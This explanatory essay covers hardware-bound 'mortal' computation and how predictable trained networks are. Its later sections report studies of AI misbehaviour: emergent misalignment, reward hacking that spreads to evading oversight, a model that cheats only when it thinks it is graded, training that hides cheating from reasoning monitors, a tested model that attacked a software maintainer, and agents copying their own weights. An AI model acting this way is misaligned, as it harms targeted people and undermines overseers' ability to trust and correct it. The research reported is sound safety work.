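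Conrad's tradeoff between programmability and efficiency appears in the energy estimates. In Wang's model, each extra bit of precision in the couplings doubles the energy per picture, so going from 4 bits to 8 raises it from 23 microjoules to about 360. Keeping 4 bits but connecting every oscillator to every other raises it to about 2,500 microjoules. Whitelam's estimates are so low partly because they assume couplings that are fixed in the hardware and need no power while the machine runs. The owner of such a chip could not give it a new task without changing the hardware.

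## Computation tied to one piece of hardware

Some machines depend so heavily on the quirks of one piece of hardware that a second piece, built to the same plan and given the same settings, may not work at all. These machines are the strongest candidates for ones that nobody can program in the ordinary sense. By contrast, a factory could make a thousand chips with the same fixed couplings, and they would all do roughly the same job.

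### A circuit evolved on a chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to configure part of a chip to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells. A user sets what each cell does, and how it connects to its neighbours, by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit was supposed to output five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

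The task would have been easy with a clock or an external timing circuit, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought it was impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by recombining strings, favouring the better ones, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. Earlier experiments had failed because their scoring depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise the score.

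The best of the first 50 circuits put out five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 the only remaining errors were brief glitches, which were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. About 14 days of that went to testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each.

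To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program freeze randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and release them if the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no path of wires to the output, yet freezing them harmed the circuit. Freezing one caused severe problems, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests indicated that they altered the timing of signals passing through or beside them.

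Digital designers normally prevent such effects by restricting how parts can interact, which is the sacrifice Conrad said programmability requires. Thompson's search had no such restrictions. The cells are physically small amplifiers, and the evolved circuit used them as amplifiers instead of as logic gates.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson's measurements show a milder effect. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

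Thompson also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, a circuit scored perfectly in the new region. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a stronger dependence on the chip. They evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate. It produced nothing on two other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different rate on a third. In a refrigerator at 7°C, the original chip gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. Even an oscillator they designed by hand ran at 9.37 million cycles a second on one chip and 9.91 million on another. Conventional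 digital circuits tolerate such differences because a clock gives every part time to settle. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of the tone experiment on a modern chip, so Thompson's result was not peculiar to one discontinued model.

The 1,800 bits are as explicit as any program, and anyone can copy them. But the chip's manual describes logic gates, and no one could use it to work out what this circuit does. Neither a digital simulation nor a version built from separate components reproduced the behaviour. Engineers who probed the circuit found that it settles on the right output within 200 billionths of a second after each pulse ends, but they could not detect any activity during the pulse. They never established how the circuit retained the pulse's length, though one guess was that stray charge slowly built up.

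Although the same engineers did not fully understand the circuit, they could show that every pulse resets its logic to a fixed state. This makes it very unlikely that the circuit would work for months and then suddenly change its behaviour.

### The circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe circuits that Layzell evolved from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

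Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. In some of the others, the circuit had become a radio receiver, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. It amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during a two-millisecond test to score well.

Other circuits relied on equipment that nobody had considered part of them. Some needed the oscilloscope Layzell was measuring them with, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After Layzell reloaded their settings, these circuits worked whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think they depended on some starting condition, such as a charge, that only one order produced. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical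 ones changed the oscillators' frequency by as much as 30%.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to decide in advance which outside influences to include. Anyone who had to certify such a circuit as safe would face the same problem. They could test it at different temperatures and supply voltages, but they would be very unlikely to think of testing the effect of the soldering iron.

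The radio also resulted from a poorly specified score, which rewarded a strong, steady signal near the right frequency but did not require the circuit to generate it. A simulated circuit can exploit such a score too, but only through effects that someone has put in the simulation.

### Living neurons on a chip

A culture of nerve cells is even harder to program than an evolved circuit, because nobody can load its connections from a file. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. They called the system DishBrain. *Playing Brains* reports about a million cells per chip.

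Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where they stimulated the cells and how often. The computer measured activity in other areas of the culture and used it to move the paddle up or down. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The design followed a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, according to which neurons should change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

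Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next 15 over 399 sessions, including controls. The neurons' rallies got longer. Rallies did not lengthen when random noise moved the paddle, when the chip held only nutrient fluid, or when the neurons received no information about the ball. Human neurons at first played worse than most of the controls, but later played better than all of them.

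In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, the neurons improved significantly only if they received the two kinds of feedback; information about the ball's position was not enough. Performance in the later part of the sessions did not change significantly from day to day over the three days of the experiment. The cultures learned within a session, but there was no clear sign that they built on that learning the next day. The "sentience" in the title means only responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is a much weaker claim than that the neurons feel anything.

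The Australian company behind DishBrain now sells a successor, the CL1. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes a demonstration with a more complicated video game than DishBrain's. Each unit has around 200,000 neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. In August 2026, NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, announced a prototype data centre built with the company. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports that the prototype has 20 units, which use about 25 watts each by the company's figures. That is very little power, but judging efficiency also requires measuring how much useful computing the neurons do.

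Cortical Labs calls its CL1 "code deployable". Users write ordinary programs that determine what signals the neurons receive and how the computer interprets their responses. Even a program that times every signal exactly does not specify how the neurons will respond.

### Hinton's mortal computation

When the cells in a CL1 die, whatever they have learned is lost. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed accepting the same kind of loss in artificial hardware. His "mortal computation" is learned computation that works only on the hardware where it was learned. Ordinary software is immortal in that its owner can run it on another machine when the first one breaks.

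For the same weights to work on every chip, manufacturers must make the chips behave identically, and the circuits must use enough energy to keep each 0 and 1 distinct. Hinton suggested that engineers could instead build cheap analog devices, no two quite alike. Each device would learn to use its own connections and irregularities, and might run a very large network on a few watts.

A device whose computation is tied to its own hardware is hard to train, because the standard training method needs an exact description of that hardware. Engineers have several ways around this, including Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer on its own objective without information from later layers.

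In one version, the network receives each picture with a label, which may be right (a cat labelled "cat") or wrong (a cat labelled "dog"). Each layer has a "goodness", the sum of the squares of its units' outputs. Training raises the goodness above a threshold for right labels and lowers it below the threshold for wrong ones. If a layer's three units output 1, 2 and 0, its goodness is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. With a threshold of 3, that is high enough for a right label but too high for a wrong one.

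For the usual kind of unit, a small change in a weight changes the goodness by 2xy times that amount, where x is the input on that connection and y is the unit's output. Both quantities are available at the connection. Before the next layer receives the outputs, the network scales them to a standard overall size, so that 1, 2 and 0 become about 0.45, 0.89 and 0. Otherwise the next layer could reproduce the previous layer's result from the size of the signal alone. To classify a new picture, the user tries it with each label and chooses the label with the highest total goodness.

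An engineer could put an unknown piece of analog circuitry between two layers, and both layers could still learn. But Hinton tested the algorithm on digital computers, where it was somewhat slower than the standard method and performed slightly worse on several small problems. A physical device would also have to measure the outputs and make the small changes accurately enough for learning to work.

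### What makes a computation mortal

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls a computation immortal if it combines operations from some reference set, such as the instructions that a family of processors can carry out, and mortal if no such set exists. Read literally, this definition makes every computation immortal, because a computation could serve as its own reference set. Kleiner's discussion supplies the missing condition that a whole class of hardware must implement the reference operations.

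With that condition, the definition fits Thompson's circuit well. The chip's maker guarantees that every chip of that model performs the listed logic operations, but the evolved circuit relies on delays and stray effects that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Kleiner also distinguishes two readings of Hinton. In the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary digital computation whose details no outsider fully knows. In the second, it uses properties of the hardware that go beyond what a Turing machine can do. The experiments support only the first reading. Nobody could simulate Thompson's circuit successfully, but a digital program can easily tell two tones apart, and noise would wipe out any advantage that depended on infinitely precise quantities. Kleiner needs something closer to the second reading for the paper's main argument, that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one.

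Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that artificial general intelligence may require computation tied to one piece of hardware. They start with the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, which is kT ln 2, or about 2.8 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. This limit has little effect on the energy use of present computers, since an operation that takes one picojoule uses about 350 million times as much. More practically, they note that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic. They therefore propose that the hardware compute where it stores its weights.

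That is a good reason to combine memory and processing, but not necessarily to give up copying. Mythic's analog chips already multiply inside their memory cells, and the company can load the same trained network onto many of them. The case for mortality depends on the additional savings from letting the chips differ, which nobody has yet measured on a large machine.

Ororbia and Friston also argue that intelligence in living things is tied to the need to stay alive. An organism has to maintain itself in surroundings that could destroy it, and they think this gives it reasons to learn and act. That may well explain how animals became intelligent. It is weaker evidence that machines must become intelligent the same way, because digital networks have become far more capable since 2023 without having to keep themselves alive. They accept that mortal programs could be brittle and would be hard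 to move to other hardware.

Herbert Jaeger, a computer scientist who helped to invent reservoir computing, expects that brain-like devices with individual differences will need individual training. A manufacturer could then no longer develop one program and install it on every device. Thompson's experiment gives some idea of how long the training might take. The first circuit took 5,000 generations, or about two weeks of testing, but adapting the population to a new region took only 100, or about seven hours. If other devices were as similar as those two regions, each could start from an earlier device's settings and need only brief retraining. This may not always work, since Whitley and colleagues' circuit produced nothing on two chips.

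### Sharing what machines learn

By 2023 Hinton had come to argue that digital machines might be a better form of intelligence than biological brains. He thought their decisive advantage was that identical copies can share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies of a network are each trained on a different part of a library. Each copy computes how its weights should change, and the computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one learns from all the text.

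Mortal machines, whose computation is tied to one piece of hardware, cannot share what they learn by copying weights, because one machine's weights are of little use to another. An untrained machine instead has to learn from a trained machine's answers, adjusting itself until it gives similar ones. Engineers call this distillation when they do it with digital networks. People teach each other in much the same way, since nobody can copy the connections in a teacher's brain into a pupil's.

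Copying a network's weights can be far faster than teaching a pupil from its answers. The owner of a digital cat-and-dog network can copy all 400 million bits of its weights in seconds, while each answer of "cat" or "dog" conveys at most one bit. The teacher's full scores, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", convey more, and the pupil doesn't need all 400 million bits, because many different sets of weights sort pictures equally well. Even so, the pupil may have to see a very large number of pictures.

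Whitley and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale. Loading each candidate circuit took about 3.5 seconds, so loading 50 circuits in each of 100 generations took nearly five hours. With 50 interchangeable chips, they could have loaded a whole generation at once and cut the total loading time to about six minutes. But a good score on one chip did not guarantee a good score on another, so they could not divide the work among several chips.

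Mortal machines might still be worthwhile for jobs in which energy matters more than shared learning. A sensor that monitors one pump for decades might gain little from what other sensors have learned and would benefit from adapting to its own pump. But a general-purpose assistant has to learn from what millions of people have written, and repeating that learning on every machine would be a great disadvantage.

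Distillation also weakens the claim that a mortal machine's abilities must die with it. Someone can give the machine many inputs, record its outputs and train a digital network to imitate them. The network doesn't have to reproduce the machine's physics. For example, a few lines of code that measure the length of each pulse can do the job of Thompson's circuit, even though simulations of the circuit itself failed. If noise makes the outputs vary, the network can learn how often each output occurs.

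A digital copy is reliable only under conditions like those in which the original was recorded. A copy of one of Layzell's oscillators, trained on recordings made while the soldering iron was on, would keep oscillating after the iron was unplugged, but the original would stop. Testing a machine that learns can also change it. In DishBrain, the neurons are tested with the same kind of signals that train them, so the culture may change before the experimenter has run enough tests.

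### Testing and restoring a machine without a copy

Developers can test a digital network by running an identical copy where it can do no harm. They can tell the copy that it controls a power station, try to trick it into misbehaving and delete it afterwards. With a mortal machine, they have to test the one they intend to use. If it learns from experience, it may also learn from the tests. The results are also only a limited guide to how the next machine from the same factory will behave.

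Testing also takes longer. Three million trials can show a failure rate below one in a million. At one trial a second each, a thousand digital copies would finish them in 50 minutes. A single mortal machine would need almost 35 days, and its behaviour might drift in the meantime.

If a new round of training makes a digital network dangerous, its owner can go back to a saved copy of the earlier weights. Investigators can also use saved weights to replay an accident as often as they like, if they have recorded the inputs and any random numbers. Reloading an analog device's settings may not restore its behavior, even if those settings are digital. Layzell could reload every switch correctly and still get a circuit that did not work, because the order in which the computer set the switches had left the hardware in a different state. A living culture has no file of settings to reload.

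Owners can reduce these losses by recording every input and output. On a CL1, conventional software handles all the signals, so a user could keep a complete record of a session. The record would help investigators see what happened, but they could not rerun the session with one signal changed to test whether that signal was the cause.

Being tied to one piece of hardware also has advantages for oversight. A thief who copies the weights of a digital network can run it on any suitable computer, and a digital agent with access to its own weights might copy itself to a rented server. Neither would work for a truly mortal machine. People would have to build and train each new machine, and an owner who destroyed one would know that no identical copy was running elsewhere. A flaw in one machine would not automatically appear in all the others, though inspectors would have to look for different flaws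 in each.

This protection depends on how tightly the computation is tied to its hardware. If a new device needs only a few hours of retraining, someone with a factory could still produce thousands of near-copies. A machine connected to the internet could also train a digital network to imitate it, and anyone could then copy that network.

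## How far trained networks are specified and predictable

The owner of a digital neural network can copy it and replay its answers exactly, but may not have chosen or expected those answers. Long before such networks existed, people were arguing about whether a machine can do anything its makers did not put into it.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In his 1950 paper, Turing replied that Lovelace had seen no evidence of a machine that could do more. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that learned.

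Turing also answered a stronger objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what to expect. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. For example, a programmer may know every instruction in a program without knowing whether it will ever stop.

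The gap would be wider with the "child machine" that Turing wanted to educate. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing saw that a learning machine might seem contradictory, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while learning changes other, more modest rules that hold only for a time. He compared this to the United States Constitution. In a modern network, the training code is like the constitution and the weights are like the laws passed under it.

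By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers from its own wins and losses. It began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained the principle behind such machines in a warning about automation, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The machine he described scores each possible move on several factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and gives each factor a weight. Suppose a move loses one piece but opens up two more moves. If a piece counts for 3 and a move for 1, the score is −1. After studying its past games, the machine might reduce the weight of a piece to 1.5. The score is then +0.5, and the machine may choose a sacrifice that it would have rejected before.

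Wiener wrote that checkers machines could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that the machines had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control", and he rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but thought they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. For example, the owner of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could go bankrupt before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the rules for winning left out what a country wanted, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points and destroy that country.

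Samuel replied in *Science* a few months later. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also wrote. Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. Looking back on the dispute, he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained that people who shared it were blaming computers for human failings.

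But Wiener never claimed that machines had a will of their own, and his examples do not depend on that. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel was right that the owner is responsible for the unsold bottles, but people can be responsible for outcomes they did not want or foresee.

### What the training recipe settles

Samuel's reply applies to modern networks too, because training is a program. It starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. If engineers run the same code on the same examples with the same seed, and the computer adds its numbers in the same order, they get exactly the same weights. A person could in principle do the whole calculation by hand. Every digital network therefore has a program that fully specifies its behaviour.

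Nobody has a reason to prefer one random seed to another, but the choice can greatly affect how a trained network behaves. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of Google's language network BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies learned from the same examples and differed only in their random choices. On ordinary test sentences, they all got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the worst copy got every answer wrong and the best got 66.2% right.

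Some copies evidently relied on whether the two sentences contained the same words. This shortcut works for most of the training examples, so those examples did little to rule it out, and the random choices determined how much each copy depended on it. A developer who had trained one copy and given it only the usual test could not have known whether it relied on the shortcut.

Samuel wrote the list of factors in his checkers program himself, and the machine mainly adjusted how much each one counted. A developer could read the list and find that the program weighed pieces and mobility. Because there were only a few dozen numbers, Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" were easy to trace back to him. BERT has more than 100 million weights, none of which is labeled with a factor such as "word order".

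### Examples, rewards and written rules

Developers of language models specify behaviour in several ways, mostly one after another. They first train the model to continue text one token at a time, using a collection that may contain ten trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 228,000 years to finish it. Developers filter the text with software and check samples, but nobody knows everything it contains, so nobody can list what the model might learn from it.

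The developers then train the model on examples of good replies, or on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. This data reflects what the raters happened to like. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay on how models extend what they learn, suggests that raters' preferences explain why chatbots write in the style of clickbait. A model may keep doing this after the user has repeatedly asked it to stop.

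For tasks such as programming, an automatic grader can replace human raters. It runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward if the code passes. Developers can then train on far more problems than people could mark, but the grader checks only whether the tests pass. If a program is supposed to sort any list and the tests contain only three lists, the model can get full marks by writing a program that stores those three lists already sorted. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it is a small-scale version of the problem in Wiener's war game.

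Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of a business using the model, then those of the business's customers. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but relies mainly on explaining the company's reasons in the hope that the model will use good judgement in cases that no rule covers.

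These documents are specifications in the ordinary sense, but a computer doesn't carry them out line by line like a program. Developers use them to write training examples and grade replies, and may train a model to refer to the text when it reasons. The documents can therefore affect behaviour only as far as training succeeds, and a model can recite a rule and then break it.

Written specifications also leave gaps. Turing thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, since a fault might show red and green together. To find similar cases, Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). Each request set one reasonable principle against another, such as a business's profits against fairness to its customers. The responses of twelve leading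 models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models also broke their own Model Spec much more often in cases where they disagreed with one another. The Model Spec sometimes gave conflicting instructions or was too vague to settle the matter.

A company can add a rule whenever it finds such a case, as legislators do. But a small amount of new training can change how a model behaves in matters the training didn't cover, and a new law doesn't usually affect people that way.

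### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley, Evans and colleagues described this discovery in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security hole without warning the user. None of the examples mentioned politics, history or health.

Betley and colleagues then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, whereas the original model gave no misaligned answers. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how the retrained model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

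Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

In another version of the experiment, the users explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The replies contained the same code, but training on them did not make the model broadly misaligned. What the model learned therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself. One plausible explanation is that the model had already learned from its original training text which kinds of behaviour tend to go together. Writing code that secretly harms its user fits a malicious character, so training the model to do this may have made it more likely to act like that character in other ways.

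A follow-up by some of the same researchers fits this explanation. They trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then behaved like someone from the nineteenth century in other ways, for example by asserting that a woman's place was in the home. A developer who checked the training examples one by one would have found nothing wrong with them.

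Such changes can be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples brought a misaligned model back to normal. This helps only if someone has noticed the problem. The result also suggests that good behaviour may spread as readily as bad. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, speculated that the original discovery was very good news for this reason.

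### How far cheating spreads

Insecure code was an artificial test, but reward hacking happens in ordinary training. Several groups have trained models to cheat and then looked for changes in their other behavior. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, the model cheated by actively evading oversight 50% of the time, up from 23%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the cheating did not have to generalise far.

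MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also did worse on every test of misalignment they tried. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a later attempt to reproduce this with models and tools that anyone can download. These models cheated consistently, but they became severely misaligned on only some of the tests.

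Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found another pattern in August 2026. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they deliberately trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. It cheated constantly on anything that looked like a graded task. Otherwise it behaved as well as the normal model, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do either if the researchers told it it was being graded and put a visible grader in its surroundings.

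Cheating thus spread widely in one experiment, patchily in another and only to graded tasks in a third. The models and training methods differed, and no one has a theory that predicts which pattern will occur. The results for Hacker Opus also make ordinary safety tests harder to interpret. If a model behaves worse whenever a situation looks like an exam, tests may exaggerate how badly it behaves with real users. A model that behaves better in exams would look safer than it is, which is a more dangerous error.

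Developers can reduce cheating even without such a theory. In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan measured how often current models cheated across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These companies presumably all want honest work from their models, so the gap shows how much cheating depends on the details of training.

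Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat in a week has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

### What a model writes and what it does

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, often with the help of another model, to catch bad behaviour before it causes harm. The text is not a fully reliable way to predict a model's next step, because training can change the text without changing the behaviour.

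*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are typical of cheating became 26% more frequent. Among the cases where the model cheated, the share in which it didn't mention cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

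If the model cheated 100 times in some period at the start and the number of cases rose by the same 26%, it would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 cases at first and about 80 of 126 by the end. A supervisor who counted only the mentions would have concluded that cheating had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter.

In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in another model. The engineers had wanted to discourage shortcuts, but the training discouraged the model from writing about them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, so that the monitors remain useful.

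Training can also teach a model to reveal what influences its answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught one model to acknowledge when a hint influenced it. They then gave this model and an ordinary one questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one, and rewarded both models for giving those answers. After this training, 88% of the ordinary model's replies followed the hint without admitting it, compared with 6% for the model taught to acknowledge hints. The rewards still encouraged that model to use the hints, but it mentioned their influence 94% of the time, so anyone reading its reasoning could usually tell.

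Asking a model directly is no more reliable. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test. The institute found no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with changes. When researchers told the model that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

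The model could therefore apply the relevant rule when asked about it but did not follow it in the middle of a long task. Developers need to test a model's conduct on the task itself, because questions about its constitution only test its knowledge of the document. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

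### What developers can forecast

Some properties of a network are predictable years before anyone builds it. The best known is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. If the model gave the right token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over a large amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

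L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because human writing is not completely predictable.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. With about the same computing, the company could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built the smaller model, and it did better on nearly all their tests. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fitted numbers, but the formula's general form has held up well.

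OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar success, in which the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The loss is an average, like a room's temperature, and OpenAI did not need to predict any of GPT-4's individual weights to forecast it.

But users don't care about the loss. When it drops from 1.99 to 1.94, the typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.7% to 14.4%, and users can't tell from that whether the model can do someone's accounts. Forecasters have therefore looked for trends in broader measures of ability.

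The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives a horizon of about seven hours in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The earlier trend correctly predicted exponential progress, but the forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. An error of a few months in the doubling time soon produces a large error in the predicted horizon.

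Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. The best model's score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would normally take four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. Such trends are useful for planning, for example when a government has to decide how soon to prepare for a certain level of ability. They are much less useful for predicting which tasks the next model will be able to do.

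### Forecasts for particular tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data to see how often performance on a single task improved as the loss fell, in a regular pattern that could be extrapolated to larger models. It did so for only 39% of the tasks. On others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, stayed flat or got worse as the models improved. Small changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could also completely change the pattern for a task.

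Part of the reason is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right independently 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady progress on each step therefore looks like a sudden leap on the whole task. Multiplying the probabilities also magnifies errors in a forecast. A forecast of 95% per step, give or take two percentage points, implies a success rate on the whole task of anywhere from 23% to 54%.

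Forecasters can deal with this by predicting the steps instead of the whole task, or by measuring partial success. OpenAI did something similar when it predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. But other reversals have no such explanation. The GPT-4 report mentions a task of judging whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if the gambler lost. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got almost every question right.

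Developers can remove much of this uncertainty by testing the finished model. The 100 copies of BERT all scored within 1.2 percentage points of one another on familiar sentences, so a developer who tested one would have known roughly what to expect from the rest. Such a test is reliable as long as future inputs resemble those in it. The usual test failed for the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer because it contained few like them.

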